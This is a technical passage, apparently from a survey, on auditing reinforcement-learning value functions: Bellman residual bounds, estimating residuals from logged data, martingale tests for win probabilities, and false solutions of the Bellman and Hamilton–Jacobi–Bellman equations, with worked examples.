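The √p appears because no occupancy can exceed 1 and no frequency in the data is below p, so no ratio can exceed 1/p. For b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10 if the rarest pair has a probability of 1%, 100 if it has a probability of one in 10,000, and 1,000 if it has a probability of one in a million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 100, so the last two bounds are not useful. Since p can be at most one divided by the number of state-action pairs, even a perfectly even log of a task with a million pairs gives a bound of 1,000. K can stay small in a huge task if the logged data and the policy cover the same parts of it.

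Zitovsky and colleagues also bound the loss from acting greedily on the estimate, by 2b/(p(1 − γ)²). With p = 1% and the other numbers as before, that is 20,000. A theorem of Xie and Jiang leads to a much smaller figure. They show that the greedy policy's loss depends on only two signed averages, one over the best policy's occupancy and one over the greedy policy's. Both ratios are at most 1/p, so the loss is at most 2b/(√p(1 − γ)), or 20. Their result also implies that an auditor needs a log that covers more than the best policy, because an overrated action can lead the greedy policy into situations that the best policy would avoid.

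Coverage can be better than K suggests if the residuals have a known structure. Suppose we know that the residual is a weighted sum of ten given features of the state and action. Jiang and Xie explain that the data then only need enough variety in those features to determine the ten weights, which give the residual everywhere, including in states missing from the log. The assumption about structure needs justification, though. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying such results to the features of an arbitrary deep network can create misleading confidence. Steier advises estimating coverage first and, where it is poor, reporting a range of values and delaying deployment until more data are available.

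### What the data cannot rule out

One way to get such a range is to consider every value function that would have passed the same test. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a large class of candidate Q functions. For a given policy, they keep each candidate whose estimated mean squared residual on the data is below a threshold, then find the lowest and highest starting values among the candidates they kept. The threshold has to be high enough that sampling noise doesn't exclude the true Q^π, and it can be lower with more data.

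If the true function is among the survivors, the true starting value lies between those two numbers, and any claim outside that range is wrong. A claim inside the range may still be off by as much as the distance to the farther end, and the checker can't rule that out without more data or stronger assumptions.

In the two-state example, suppose we know only that values lie between 0 and 100. Every pair x and x/0.99 within those limits is consistent with the data, so the starting state's value could be anything from 0 to 99. If we add one transition in which s₁ returns to itself with a reward of 0, the value of s₁ must be 0, and so must the starting state's value.

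The checker can compute the range, at least in principle, without knowing the policy's occupancy, which the bound with K requires. The range also reflects how much a gap in the data matters. Suppose the log lacks only a state that the policy reaches after 300 steps. That state's value could be anywhere from 0 to 100, but γ³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the range at the start is only about 5 wide. Xie and colleagues make the more general point that gaps do little harm if the surviving functions agree closely where data are missing.

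The method is designed for choosing policies, and it picks the one whose lowest surviving value is highest. This guards against choosing a policy that looks good only because its values haven't been tested. Searching a large class for the extremes is usually too slow, so the method also has a practical version that penalises residuals instead of imposing a strict threshold.

In *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020) compute the range directly for tasks with deterministic rewards and transitions. They assume that Q changes by at most η per unit of distance between state-action pairs, so each logged pair limits the values nearby. Their algorithm starts with a very loose upper limit at each logged pair and repeatedly tightens it, using the reward and the current upper limit at the next state. A mirror-image calculation raises the lower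 limit. The checker can stop at any point and still have a valid range, whichever policies produced the data.

The final width of the range is at most 2η/(1 − γ) times the largest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest logged one. With η = 1, γ = 0.99 and a largest distance of 0.05, the width is at most 10. Halving the largest distance takes about twice as many data points in one dimension but about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

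A small class of candidate functions gives a narrow range, but if it excludes the true function, the range may exclude the true value too. This could happen in Tang and colleagues' method with a robot near the edge of a drop, where a small step changes the value far more than η allows. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, offer some protection by using two classes, one of value functions and one of occupancy ratios. Their interval is valid if either class is adequate, and its width then reflects how far the other falls short. If both are inadequate, the guarantee does not hold.

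## Can the residual be measured from data?

Most of the bounds in the previous section start from the mean squared residual, but a log gives only TD errors. The noise in these errors does not average out once they are squared, so correct values can have a higher mean squared TD error than wrong ones.

### Why squared TD errors mislead

Call r + γV(s′) the one-step target. At a given state, the target varies with the action, the reward and the next state, and its mean is (T^πV)(s). The TD error is therefore the residual plus a random deviation that averages zero. When we square this sum and take the average, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

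mean squared TD error = mean squared residual + average variance of the one-step target

The state in the opening section that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean squared TD error of 1 even when its claimed value is the correct 1. A state that always pays 1 on leaving but has a claimed value of 1.5 has TD errors of size 0.5, so its mean squared TD error is 0.25, a quarter of the error for the correct value. More data will not fix this, because the variance term remains even with an infinite log, as Zitovsky and colleagues show.

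Jiang and Xie explain why squared error can be used to compare predictors in ordinary prediction problems with noisy targets, but not to compare value functions on one-step targets. Noise in house prices adds the same amount to every predictor's score, so it doesn't change their ranking. The one-step target contains V(s′), so the amount of noise depends on the value function being tested. The score therefore favors value functions that assign similar values to the possible next states.

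For example, suppose a coin toss leads from a starting state to H or T, and the episode then ends with a reward of 2 from H or 0 from T. Without discounting, the true values are 1 for the start, 2 for H and 0 for T. The TD error is 1 or −1 on the first step and 0 on the second, so the mean squared TD error is 0.5. If we change the value of H to 1.5 and of T to 0.5, every TD error becomes 0.5 or −0.5 and the mean squared error falls to 0.25, so an auditor who chose the values with the lower error would reject the true ones.

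*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) identified the difficulty. It is now called the double-sampling problem because Baird's proposed remedy draws two next states instead of one.

The training loss doesn't avoid the problem. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that common algorithms compute their targets from an earlier copy of the network and hold them fixed while they adjust the current one. The noise is then the same for every adjustment, so the loss is a sound guide for training. But it isn't the residual of the finished network, because it still includes the noise and compares the new values with targets computed from the old ones.

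The mean squared TD error is still useful as an upper bound on the mean squared residual, apart from sampling error, because the variance that separates them can't be negative. A very small value therefore indicates that the residual is small on average over the states in the log, but a large value may come from either noise or a large residual.

### Deterministic steps and repeated draws

A checker can measure the residual from the log alone when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. If only the policy is random, the checker can remove the noise by testing Q instead of V. Q takes the current action as an input, and at the next state the checker can average Q over the policy's known action probabilities instead of using the one action the policy took.

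In a random environment, Baird's remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, compute a TD error from each, and multiply the two errors. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average product equals the squared residual. For the state that pays 0 or 2, a claimed value of 1 gives products of 1, −1, −1 and 1 over the four equally likely pairs of outcomes, which average 0. A claimed value of 1.5 gives TD errors of 1.5 and −0.5, so the products are 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.25, the square of the residual 0.5.

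This requires a simulator that can return to the same state, the third of the four levels of access in the opening section. If restoring the state also restores the simulator's random-number generator, both draws will be identical and the product will be an ordinary squared TD error. A log from a large system rarely contains the same state twice. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) notes that, without a simulator, researchers found the Bellman error difficult to use as a training objective.

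### Predicting the one-step target

A checker who has only a log can estimate the mean of the target from similar states. This is an ordinary regression problem, because a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean of its targets. Zitovsky and colleagues built a procedure on this idea, Supervised Bellman Validation, to choose among several estimates of Q*:

1. Split the logged episodes at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation.
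2. Train each candidate Q function on the training episodes.
3. For one candidate, calculate the one-step target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for every training transition.
4. Fit a separate regression model that predicts this target from the state and action alone. Its output is an estimate of TQ.
5. Choose the model's type and settings by how well it predicts the targets in the validation episodes.
6. Average the squared difference between Q and the regression model over the validation states and actions. This is the estimated mean squared residual.
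7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each candidate, and choose the one with the lowest estimate.

An auditor with a single finished Q function can skip the second and last steps. To test a fixed policy, the auditor would replace the maximum in the third step with an average over that policy's actions.

In the coin-toss example, the regression model would predict a target close to 1 at the start, because targets of 2 and 0 occur about equally often in the data. The residual for the claimed value of 1 would then be near zero, as it should be. Step 5 is sound because the values under test stay fixed while the regression models vary. The targets have the same noise for every model, so the model with the lowest validation error is also closest to TQ.

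The method assumes that the regression is accurate, but the regression can fail without warning. Suppose Q gives 1 to two states whose targets average 2 and 0. If the regression model can't distinguish the states, it predicts 1 for both, and the estimated residual is zero even though the true residual has magnitude 1 in each state. On one dataset from the Atari game Seaquest, Zitovsky and colleagues fitted several network designs to the targets of the same Q function. A standard older design had a validation error of 0.097, and a deeper one had 0.065. Both errors include the same noise from the targets, so the older design's mean squared regression error must have been at least the difference, about 0.03, apart from sampling error. An auditor using the older design could not have measured a mean squared residual much smaller than that.

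Using the same episodes to train Q and to fit the regression might seem to compromise the audit. Zitovsky and colleagues compared this with fitting the regression on separate data. In their test on Seaquest, the separate set was half as large, and the regression was consistently less accurate, so the benefit of independence did not make up for the loss of data. The computing cost is a bigger obstacle. Small control and health-care tasks took less than ten minutes, but each Atari dataset, with 10 million training transitions and up to 100 Q functions to test, took almost a week on six high-end graphics processors. The procedure also assumes a limited set of distinct actions, and it can't directly tune methods that train a critic together with a separate policy. (A later section covers how well it selects policies.)

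An older estimator, which Jiang and Xie credit to Antos and colleagues in 2008, uses the regression to estimate the noise in the targets. It treats the mean squared error of the best available helper function as noise and subtracts it from the mean squared TD error to estimate the mean squared residual. If the claimed value of the state that pays 0 or 2 is 1.5, the mean squared TD error is 1.25. The best prediction is 1, which has a mean squared error of 1, so the estimate is 0.25, which matches the true squared residual.

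If the set of helper functions is too limited to contain TQ, the estimator overstates the noise and understates the residual, so failing the test can be more informative than passing it. If any function predicts Q's one-step targets better than Q does on fresh data, then Q isn't the mean of those targets and violates the Bellman equation. The improvement in squared error is a lower bound on the mean squared residual. If nobody finds a better predictor, Q might be consistent or the search might have been too narrow.

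### Searching for a weighting

Instead of squaring each TD error, a checker can multiply it by a weight that depends only on the current state and action, then average the results. The noise still averages out, leaving a weighted average of residuals. This average is zero for every choice of weights exactly when the residual is zero everywhere. The checker therefore acts as an adversary, searching for weights that make the average non-zero, such as +1 where the residual is positive and −1 where it is negative.

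With the wrong values of 1.5 for H and 0.5 for T, the residuals are −0.5 at H, 0.5 at T and 0 at the start. Their plain average is zero, but weights of −1 at H and +1 at T give an average of 0.5 over those two states. The search needs some limit on the weights, because doubling them all doubles the result. One version that Jiang and Xie describe subtracts a penalty for large weights. In an equivalent form, the checker maximises the average of

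2 × weight × TD error − weight²

The best weight at each state and action is the residual itself, which makes the maximum equal to the mean squared residual. This assumes that the set of permitted weightings contains the residual or something close to it. If the set is too small, the checker may miss a violation, and if it is very large, the weighting it finds may fit noise in the log. A simple safeguard is to choose the weights on one half of the episodes and calculate the average on the other half, where it has an ordinary margin of error.

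Training with this approach requires adjusting the values and the weights against each other, and Jiang and Xie report that this can be difficult to tune with neural networks. Auditing is easier because the values stay fixed and only the weights vary.

Feng, Li and Liu showed in 2019 how to replace the search with a formula. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two state-action pairs, giving 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. The checker takes two transitions from separate episodes, multiplies their TD errors by each other and by the similarity of their state-action pairs, and averages the result over many pairs of transitions. The noise in the two transitions is independent, so it averages out just as it does with two draws from a simulator. In effect, similar states substitute for repeated visits to the same state. With a suitable kernel,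 such as a bell-shaped curve, the expected result is zero only if the residual is zero everywhere the data cover.

With a finite log, positive and negative residuals at different states can nearly cancel if the kernel is too wide. If it is too narrow, hardly any pairs count as similar and the estimate is very noisy. In 2020, Feng and colleagues used the same statistic to construct confidence intervals for a policy's expected return.

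Kernels can also compare whole distributions of returns, which may be wrong even when their averages are right. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) defines the residual by comparing the learned distribution at each state and action with the one that the Bellman equation implies. The paper proves that, for sufficiently regular distributions, this residual bounds how far the learned distribution can be from the true one.

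### Comparing two candidates

The regression, helper-function and adversarial methods all need an extra set of functions that is rich enough. In 2021 Xie and Jiang proposed BVFT (Batch Value-Function Tournament), which instead assumes that one of the candidate value functions is correct, or nearly so. BVFT chooses between value functions rather than measuring the residual of one.

Suppose the candidates are f₁ and f₂. The checker rounds their values to a grid and groups state-action pairs that match on both rounded values. Within each group, it averages each candidate's one-step targets and compares the average with the candidate's own value. If f₁ is correct, its targets average to its value at every state-action pair. Its value is also nearly constant within each group, and each group contains many transitions, so the noise largely averages out and f₁ passes in every group.

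With values between 0 and 100 and a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 groups, however many states the task has. Averaging within groups also preserves the contraction property, so if the log covers everything, only one function can pass exactly, up to rounding. A network that gives every state the same value could pass the calibration test in the previous section, but it fails this test when compared with the correct function, because the groups then separate states with different true values.

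For more than two candidates, the checker runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method's guarantee requires stronger coverage than usual and improves slowly with more data. Halving the bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for their own method, although theirs chooses only among nested classes of functions. Some extra requirement seems unavoidable. Jiang and Xie cite a proof that if we know only that the true function is among the candidates and that the log covers the policy in the ordinary sense, no method can in general guarantee an accurate estimate of the policy's return from a reasonable amount of data.

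### Identical data, different residuals

All these methods assume that the checker sees the full state. If part of the state is hidden, the residual may be impossible to determine from any amount of data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give an example in the 2018 edition of their reinforcement learning textbook.

In the first process, state A always leads to state B with a reward of 0. From B, the process either returns to A with a reward of 1 or stays in B with a reward of −1, each with probability 1/2.

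The second process has three states, A, B and B′, but neither the network nor the checker can distinguish B from B′. A gives a reward of 0 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. B always gives a reward of 1 and leads to A. B′ always gives a reward of −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability.

A log from either process contains an A followed by a run of apparent Bs. Each B has a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 1. In both processes, a run has length k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the logs are statistically identical.

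Suppose the claimed value is 0 for every state. In the first process, the expected reward is 0 in every state, so the residual is also 0 and the values are exactly right. In the second, the residual is −1 at B and 1 at B′, and the process spends a third of its time in each state, so the mean squared residual is 2/3. The mean squared TD error is 2/3 in both processes, but it is all noise in the first and all residual in the second, and there is no way to determine from the log how much of it is residual.

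A simulator that restores the hidden state would distinguish the two processes. In the first process, two draws from B would give independent rewards, and the product of their TD errors would average 0. In the second, both draws would give the same reward, so the product would always be 1.

A checker without such a simulator can measure only the average residual across situations that look alike, and that average is 0 in both processes. For some purposes the average is more relevant. Because the two logs have the same statistics, the average return after an apparent B is 0 in both, so 0 is the best forecast for anyone who can't tell B from B′.

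### A test that needs only win probabilities

In some tasks, the checker doesn't need to see the states. Suppose a program estimates the probability of winning a game after every move, with no discounting and a final result of 0 or 1. Let p₀, p₁, …, p_N be the estimates, with p_N as the actual result. Since there are no rewards along the way, the Bellman equation requires each estimate to equal the expected value of the next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

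The variance term that causes the double-sampling problem is now an advantage, because we can calculate what its total should be. Start with a single step:

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − 2E[pₜpₜ₊₁] + E[pₜ²]

Given what has happened up to time t, the mean of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, so E[pₜpₜ₊₁] = E[pₜ²]. The right-hand side is therefore E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²]. When we add up all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave E[p_N²] − p₀². Since p_N is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its mean is p₀. Hence

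expected sum of squared changes = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed this result into a statistical test. In one of their examples, the probability that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, and the squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

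To apply the test, the checker subtracts p₀(1 − p₀) from the sum of squared changes in each game and tests whether the differences average zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the usual normal approximation only when the squared changes in the whole dataset add up to at least 3, which takes about 12 games that start at 50%. One very erratic game can sometimes be enough to reject consistency, because consistent estimates that start at 50% produce a sum above 2.07 less than 5% of the time. A single game with too little movement is not enough, because a long series of tiny changes may be reasonable.

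If draws count as ½, the square of the final result is sometimes smaller than the result itself, so p₀(1 − p₀) becomes an upper limit on the expected sum of squared changes in the prediction. For example, if games start at p₀ = 0.5 and half end in draws, the expected sum is 0.125 instead of 0.25. Rewards of unknown size have no such limit, because there is no scale for judging whether a change is large.

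The test turns out to be a special case of the weighting approach. On each step, the squared change minus the fall in p(1 − p) equals

(2pₜ − 1) × (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The second factor is the TD error, and the first is a weight that is positive above 50% and negative below it. Too much movement therefore indicates that the estimates are too extreme, so high ones tend to fall and low ones to rise. Too little movement indicates the opposite. Like any single weighting, this one misses some violations. The weight is zero at 50%, so the test would not detect a step on which a program's estimate always rose from 50% to 75%. Estimates that ignore useful information can also pass, a problem covered in a later section.

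Random errors in the estimates increase the sum of squared changes. If each estimate contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum rises by about 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 per step. Over 100 moves that adds 0.08, almost a third of the 0.25 expected for an even game. The test should detect noise from the value network itself, but noise from the way the checker reads the estimates can make a consistent system fail.

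The second case matters for language models, whose beliefs researchers often have to infer from text. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models as they chose laboratory experiments. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated how probable they considered each option. Noise in these estimates would have made the test wrongly flag even a perfectly rational model, but the beliefs still moved too much after the researchers corrected for it. Akke and colleagues also corrected a related test from *Martingale Score* (2025), which checks whether the current belief predicts the direction of the next change. Noise biases that test too, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one.

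Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to human forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets. Predictions by over three thousand forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events moved about 20% more than the forecasters' falling uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement came close to equalling the reduction in uncertainty once they had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The baseball algorithm, which estimates the home team's chance of winning after each play, is the closest of the three to a value function. Its estimates moved slightly too little over all games from 2006 to 2010.

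## Can wrong values satisfy the equation exactly?

Wrong values can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, in every state, when there is no discounting. Our earlier proof that values with a residual of zero in every state must be right applies only when the discount factor is below 1. Some of the quantities people most want to check have no discounting, such as the probability that a program wins a game or that a robot reaches its destination.

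### The agent that waits for ever

Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Without discounting, the value of a state is then the probability of ever reaching the goal from there. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, give the goal itself a value of 1, so that at every other state the equation for the best policy is simply

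V(s) = max over a of E[V(s′)]

As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, giving every state the value 1 always satisfies the equation, however slim the real chances of success are, because every average on the right is then also 1. The equation holds even in a state of permanent failure, since that state leads only back to itself.

An obvious repair is to fix the value of permanent failure at 0, but false solutions can remain. Suppose that in state s the agent may wait, which returns it to s, or try, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise fails for good. The true value of s is 0.5, and the equation there is

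V(s) = max(V(s), 0.5)

where the first entry comes from waiting and the second from trying. Every claimed value from 0.5 to 1 satisfies this equation, with a residual of exactly zero.

If a planner relies on a claimed value of 0.9 for s, waiting scores 0.9 and trying scores 0.5, so it waits. Waiting returns it to s with the same two scores, so it waits forever and never reaches the goal. A planner using the correct value of 0.5 can fail too, because the two actions tie and it never reaches the goal if it always breaks the tie in favour of waiting.

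Wrong values can also satisfy the equation for a fixed policy. If the policy always tries, only V(s) = 0.5 satisfies the equation. If the policy always waits, the equation reduces to V(s) = V(s), which every number satisfies, although the true value is 0.

### Why the true answer is the lowest solution

Chatterjee and colleagues restate a standard theorem that the true probabilities are the least fixed point, meaning that no other solution is lower in any state. Applying the Bellman operator repeatedly shows why. If the values start at 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then after n applications each value is the best possible probability of reaching the goal within n steps. As n grows, these values rise towards the true probability of ever reaching it.

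Take any other solution W with values between 0 and 1. The starting values are no higher than W in any state. Applying the operator leaves W unchanged and preserves that order, since higher values at the next states can't produce a lower maximum or average. The rising sequence therefore never exceeds W, and neither does its limit, the true answer.

So an auditor who sees an exact pass knows that the claimed probabilities may be too high but can't be too low. *J-P* (2024) proves the same for sums of rewards that are never negative: there may be many solutions, and the true value is the lowest. For the probability of staying out of danger forever, the direction reverses. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the true value is then the highest solution, so a false one is too low, and the value 0 in every state always passes.

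Applying the operator repeatedly from below reaches the true values, but from other starting points it can stop before reaching them. In the example, a starting value of 0 for s becomes 0.5 after one step and stays there, while a starting value of 0.9 never changes. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes this problem in planners that start from heuristic guesses and may settle on values that are not the true probabilities.

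### Sets of states the agent never has to leave

The general cause is an end component, a set of states that some policy can stay in forever while still being able to get from any state in the set to any other. State s with its waiting action is the smallest kind. According to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), the equation for reaching a goal has only one solution if there are no end components apart from the final states, whose values are fixed.

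Larger end components are harder to spot. Suppose a robot can move freely between rooms A and B. From B it can also take a lift, which reaches its destination with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks down permanently. The true value of both rooms is 0.7, but any shared value from 0.7 to 1 satisfies the equation, because the robot can always move to the other room, which has the same value. A corridor that leads only to room A can have the same false value and also satisfy the equation.

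If the robot earned a reward on every round trip, it could collect an infinite total. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) shows that when rewards are never negative, values are finite only if end components contain no rewards. A penalty inside the loop can instead rule out wrong values. If waiting in s carries a penalty of 0.01, the equation becomes V(s) = max(V(s) − 0.01, 0.5), and only 0.5 satisfies it.

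A strict time limit also removes the false solutions, provided the state includes the number of steps left. The agent can then never return to an earlier state, so the equation determines the values one by one, from the last step backwards. Other tasks need added conditions, which a later section covers.

### What discounting changes

With discounting, the equation has only one solution, but the false values come very close to satisfying it. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent receives its reward of 1 on reaching the goal. Trying is still worth 0.5. If the claimed value is 0.9, waiting appears to be worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so the residual is 0.009 while the value error is 0.4. With γ = 0.999, the residual for the same claim falls to 0.0009.

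The planner still waits, because 0.891 is more than 0.5. A much smaller overestimate would also keep it waiting. If the claimed value is 0.51, waiting scores 0.5049, slightly more than the 0.5 for trying. The residual is then 0.0051 and the value error is 0.01, but the planner loses the whole 0.5 it could have had.

Repeated application of the operator now removes the error, but the claim of 0.9 takes 59 applications to reach 0.5.

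A small chance of leaving the loop has a similar effect to discounting. Consider an undiscounted policy that waits 99% of the time and tries 1% of the time. It will eventually try, so its true value is 0.5, and no other value satisfies the equation exactly. But a claim of 0.9 has a residual of only 0.9 − (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.004. An auditor who can measure residuals only to the nearest 0.01 could not tell the false value from the true one.

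### Zigzags in continuous time

False solutions of another kind appear when time is continuous, as in many models of vehicles and robots. The Bellman equation then becomes a differential equation, known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Take an agent on a line between −1 and 1 that moves at a speed of at most 1 and wants to reach either end as soon as possible. Let V(x) be the time it needs from x, so lower values are better. In a short time h it can move a distance h to the left or right, which gives

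V(x) = h + min(V(x − h), V(x + h))

Where V has a slope V′, moving in the better direction lowers V by about h|V′(x)|. Cancelling V(x) and dividing by h leaves

|V′(x)| = 1, with V(−1) = V(1) = 0

The right answer is the distance to the nearer end, 1 − |x|. Its slope is undefined at the sharp peak in the middle, so we can require the equation to hold only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions at isolated points. But every zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that starts and ends at 0 also meets this requirement, as *ViscoReg* (2025) explains with the same equation on a shorter interval. One such zigzag rises to 0.5, falls back to 0 at the centre and then repeats, which gives an arrival time of 0 at the centre, where the true time is 1. A zigzag with 200 equal teeth never rises above 0.005, so values close to zero everywhere can also meet the requirement.

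Mathematicians identify the right answer as the viscosity solution, a concept Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in 1983. In this problem, a viscosity solution may have peaks but not valleys. Formally, any smooth curve that touches V from above at a point must have a slope of size at most 1 there, and any smooth curve that touches V from below must have a slope of size at least 1. A horizontal line has slope 0, so it meets the condition where it touches a peak from above but violates it where it touches the bottom of a valley from below.

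The equation with a finite step h leads to the same conclusion. At the peak of 1 − |x|, both sides equal 1. At the bottom of the central valley, the left side is 0 and the right side is h + h = 2h, so the equation fails. A value of 0 means the agent has already arrived, which contradicts the right side, where it must travel to a neighbouring point and then travel further.

Random test points are likely to miss this contradiction. With h = 0.01, the zigzag with two teeth has a non-zero residual only within 0.01 of the central valley. This region covers 1% of the interval, and the residual there is never larger than 0.02. Testing the slope instead reveals the contradiction only at the exact centre, which a random point hits with probability zero.

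The differential equation still has false solutions under discounting. If a cost at time t has weight e⁻ᵗ, the discounted arrival time is v = 1 − e⁻ⱽ and the equation becomes v + |v′| = 1. Each zigzag in V becomes a false solution for v. A finite time step restores uniqueness. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, note that a step of length σ with discount rate λ gives a discount factor of e^(−λσ), which is below 1, so the operator is a contraction. However, the discount factor gets closer to 1 as the step gets shorter.

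### Neural networks that learn false solutions

Training can lead to these false solutions. Munos, Baird and Moore (1999), in *Gradient Descent Approaches to Neural-Net-Based Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation*, trained a network to satisfy the differential equation for a car that has to climb a hill. The values and the resulting control were poor, which they attributed to the network converging to one of the many false solutions.

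In *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control*, Golpashin, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens for the arrival-time problem on the interval from 0 to 1. They trained networks to minimise the squared residual from ten random starting points. Five runs ended at a false solution with the discounted form of the equation, and six with the undiscounted form. In the run they display, the network learned almost exactly the negative of the right answer, which satisfied the equation to numerical precision but gave negative arrival times.

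In *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether better sampling helps. Their agent starts at position x with time τ left and tries to finish as close as possible to 0, so the true final distance is |x| − τ or 0, whichever is larger. Every network trained on the differential equation learned |x| − τ, which is negative when the agent has time to spare. The value error was 0.5, although the sampled residual was only about 0.001. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their network design favours this false solution, so the experiment is better evidence about detecting false solutions than about how often training produces them.

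Adding test points where the residual was largest didn't help, because only 0.4% of the new points fell near the valley at x = 0. Replacing the derivatives with finite differences between nearby values spread the contradiction over a narrow band. This put 77% of the first batch of new points near the valley and cut the error to 0.044. But with evenly spread random points, the same test left an error of 0.493.

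*Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. A pursuer with speed 1.2 chases an evader with speed 1 around a circle, or through a two- or four-dimensional space that also wraps around. The value is the time until capture, up to a limit, and an exact formula gives the true value. A standard network design that represents position with sines and cosines learned a false solution in all 30 runs. On the circle, where the true capture time is never more than 4.6, the typical error was about 1.4. The median share of states with values within 5% of the truth was 44% on the circle, 33% in two dimensions and 16% in four.

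Jimenez and colleagues explain why training doesn't remove the false valleys. A smooth network has to round off each one, and the residual is large only in the rounded part. Making the valley sharper shrinks that part and lowers the average residual, even though the values on either side stay wrong. To remove the valley, training would have to pass through functions whose slopes violate the equation over a wide region. In this game, each false valley acts as an extra place where the pursuer could catch the evader, so the learned capture times are consistently too short.

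Networks that received the shortest distance between the players as an input learned the right solution in all 30 runs. Their final losses were lower than those of the standard design by a factor of roughly 70 or more, so an auditor with both networks would have had good reason to prefer the right one. But a lower loss did not always mean a smaller error. In four dimensions, a third design had a higher median loss than the standard one, 0.000071 against 0.000043, although its median error was about a fifth as large. Its loss included an extra penalty, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. An auditor with only the standard network would have seen a small loss that was still falling when training ended.

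## Which local checks amount to a proof?

Testing an inequality instead of an equation can show that the claimed values aren't too low, or that they aren't too high. A small residual doesn't show the direction of the error. If the claimed value in every state is at least as high as the value recomputed from the successor states, none of the claimed values is too low, even if the residuals are large. The reverse inequality, if it holds in every state, shows that none is too high.

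### Bounding the truth from both sides

Start with discounting, and suppose that V ≥ TV in every state, where T takes the maximum over actions. Whatever the agent does in state s₀, the claimed value is then at least the expected reward plus the discounted claimed value of the next state. We can apply the same inequality to the next state, and to the one after that:

V(s₀) ≥ expected [r₀ + γV(s₁)] ≥ expected [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)] ≥ …

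After n steps, the leftover term is γⁿ times a claimed value. If the claimed values are bounded, this term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving only the return. So V is at least the return of every policy, including the best one.

The other test concerns a single policy π. If V ≤ T^πV in every state that π can reach, the same chain runs in the other direction, and V is at most what π earns. If a function U passes the first test and a function L passes the second, then

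L ≤ V^π ≤ V* ≤ U

At any starting state, the policy falls short of the best possible return by at most U − L, with no further factor of 1/(1 − γ).

In the previous section, an agent could wait or try, and trying was worth 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a claimed value of 0.9 had a residual of only 0.009. The claim is a valid upper bound because 0.9 is more than both 0.891 for waiting and 0.5 for trying. It is not a valid lower bound for either policy, even though the residual is small. A claim of 0.49 is a valid lower bound for the policy of trying, and 0.5 is a valid upper bound, so this policy loses at most 0.01.

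Any value function whose residuals are at most C in size yields such a pair. Raising all its values by C/(1 − γ) gives a valid U, and lowering them by the same amount gives a valid L for the greedy policy. The difference is 2C/(1 − γ), the greedy bound from earlier, though a pair designed for the task can be much closer together.

The checker can ignore states that π never reaches when testing the lower bound, but for the upper bound it has to include every state that any sequence of actions could reach. Otherwise, an overlooked action might lead to a higher return than the claimed value.

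Ouerdane and colleagues apply both tests, stated for costs instead of rewards, to a single value function. In each state, no action may have an expected total cost below the claimed cost, and the claimed policy's action must have exactly that cost. If both conditions hold in every state, the value function and the policy are optimal. They verify the conditions by algebra where possible, which covers all states at once. Otherwise they use the numerical test described earlier, which is good evidence but not a proof.

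### Route planning

One-sided tests are much older than deep learning. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, an algorithm for finding the cheapest route to a goal. It uses a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the remaining cost from s. The heuristic is consistent if it is zero at the goal and never drops by more than the cost of a step:

h(s) ≤ cost of the step from s to s′ + h(s′)

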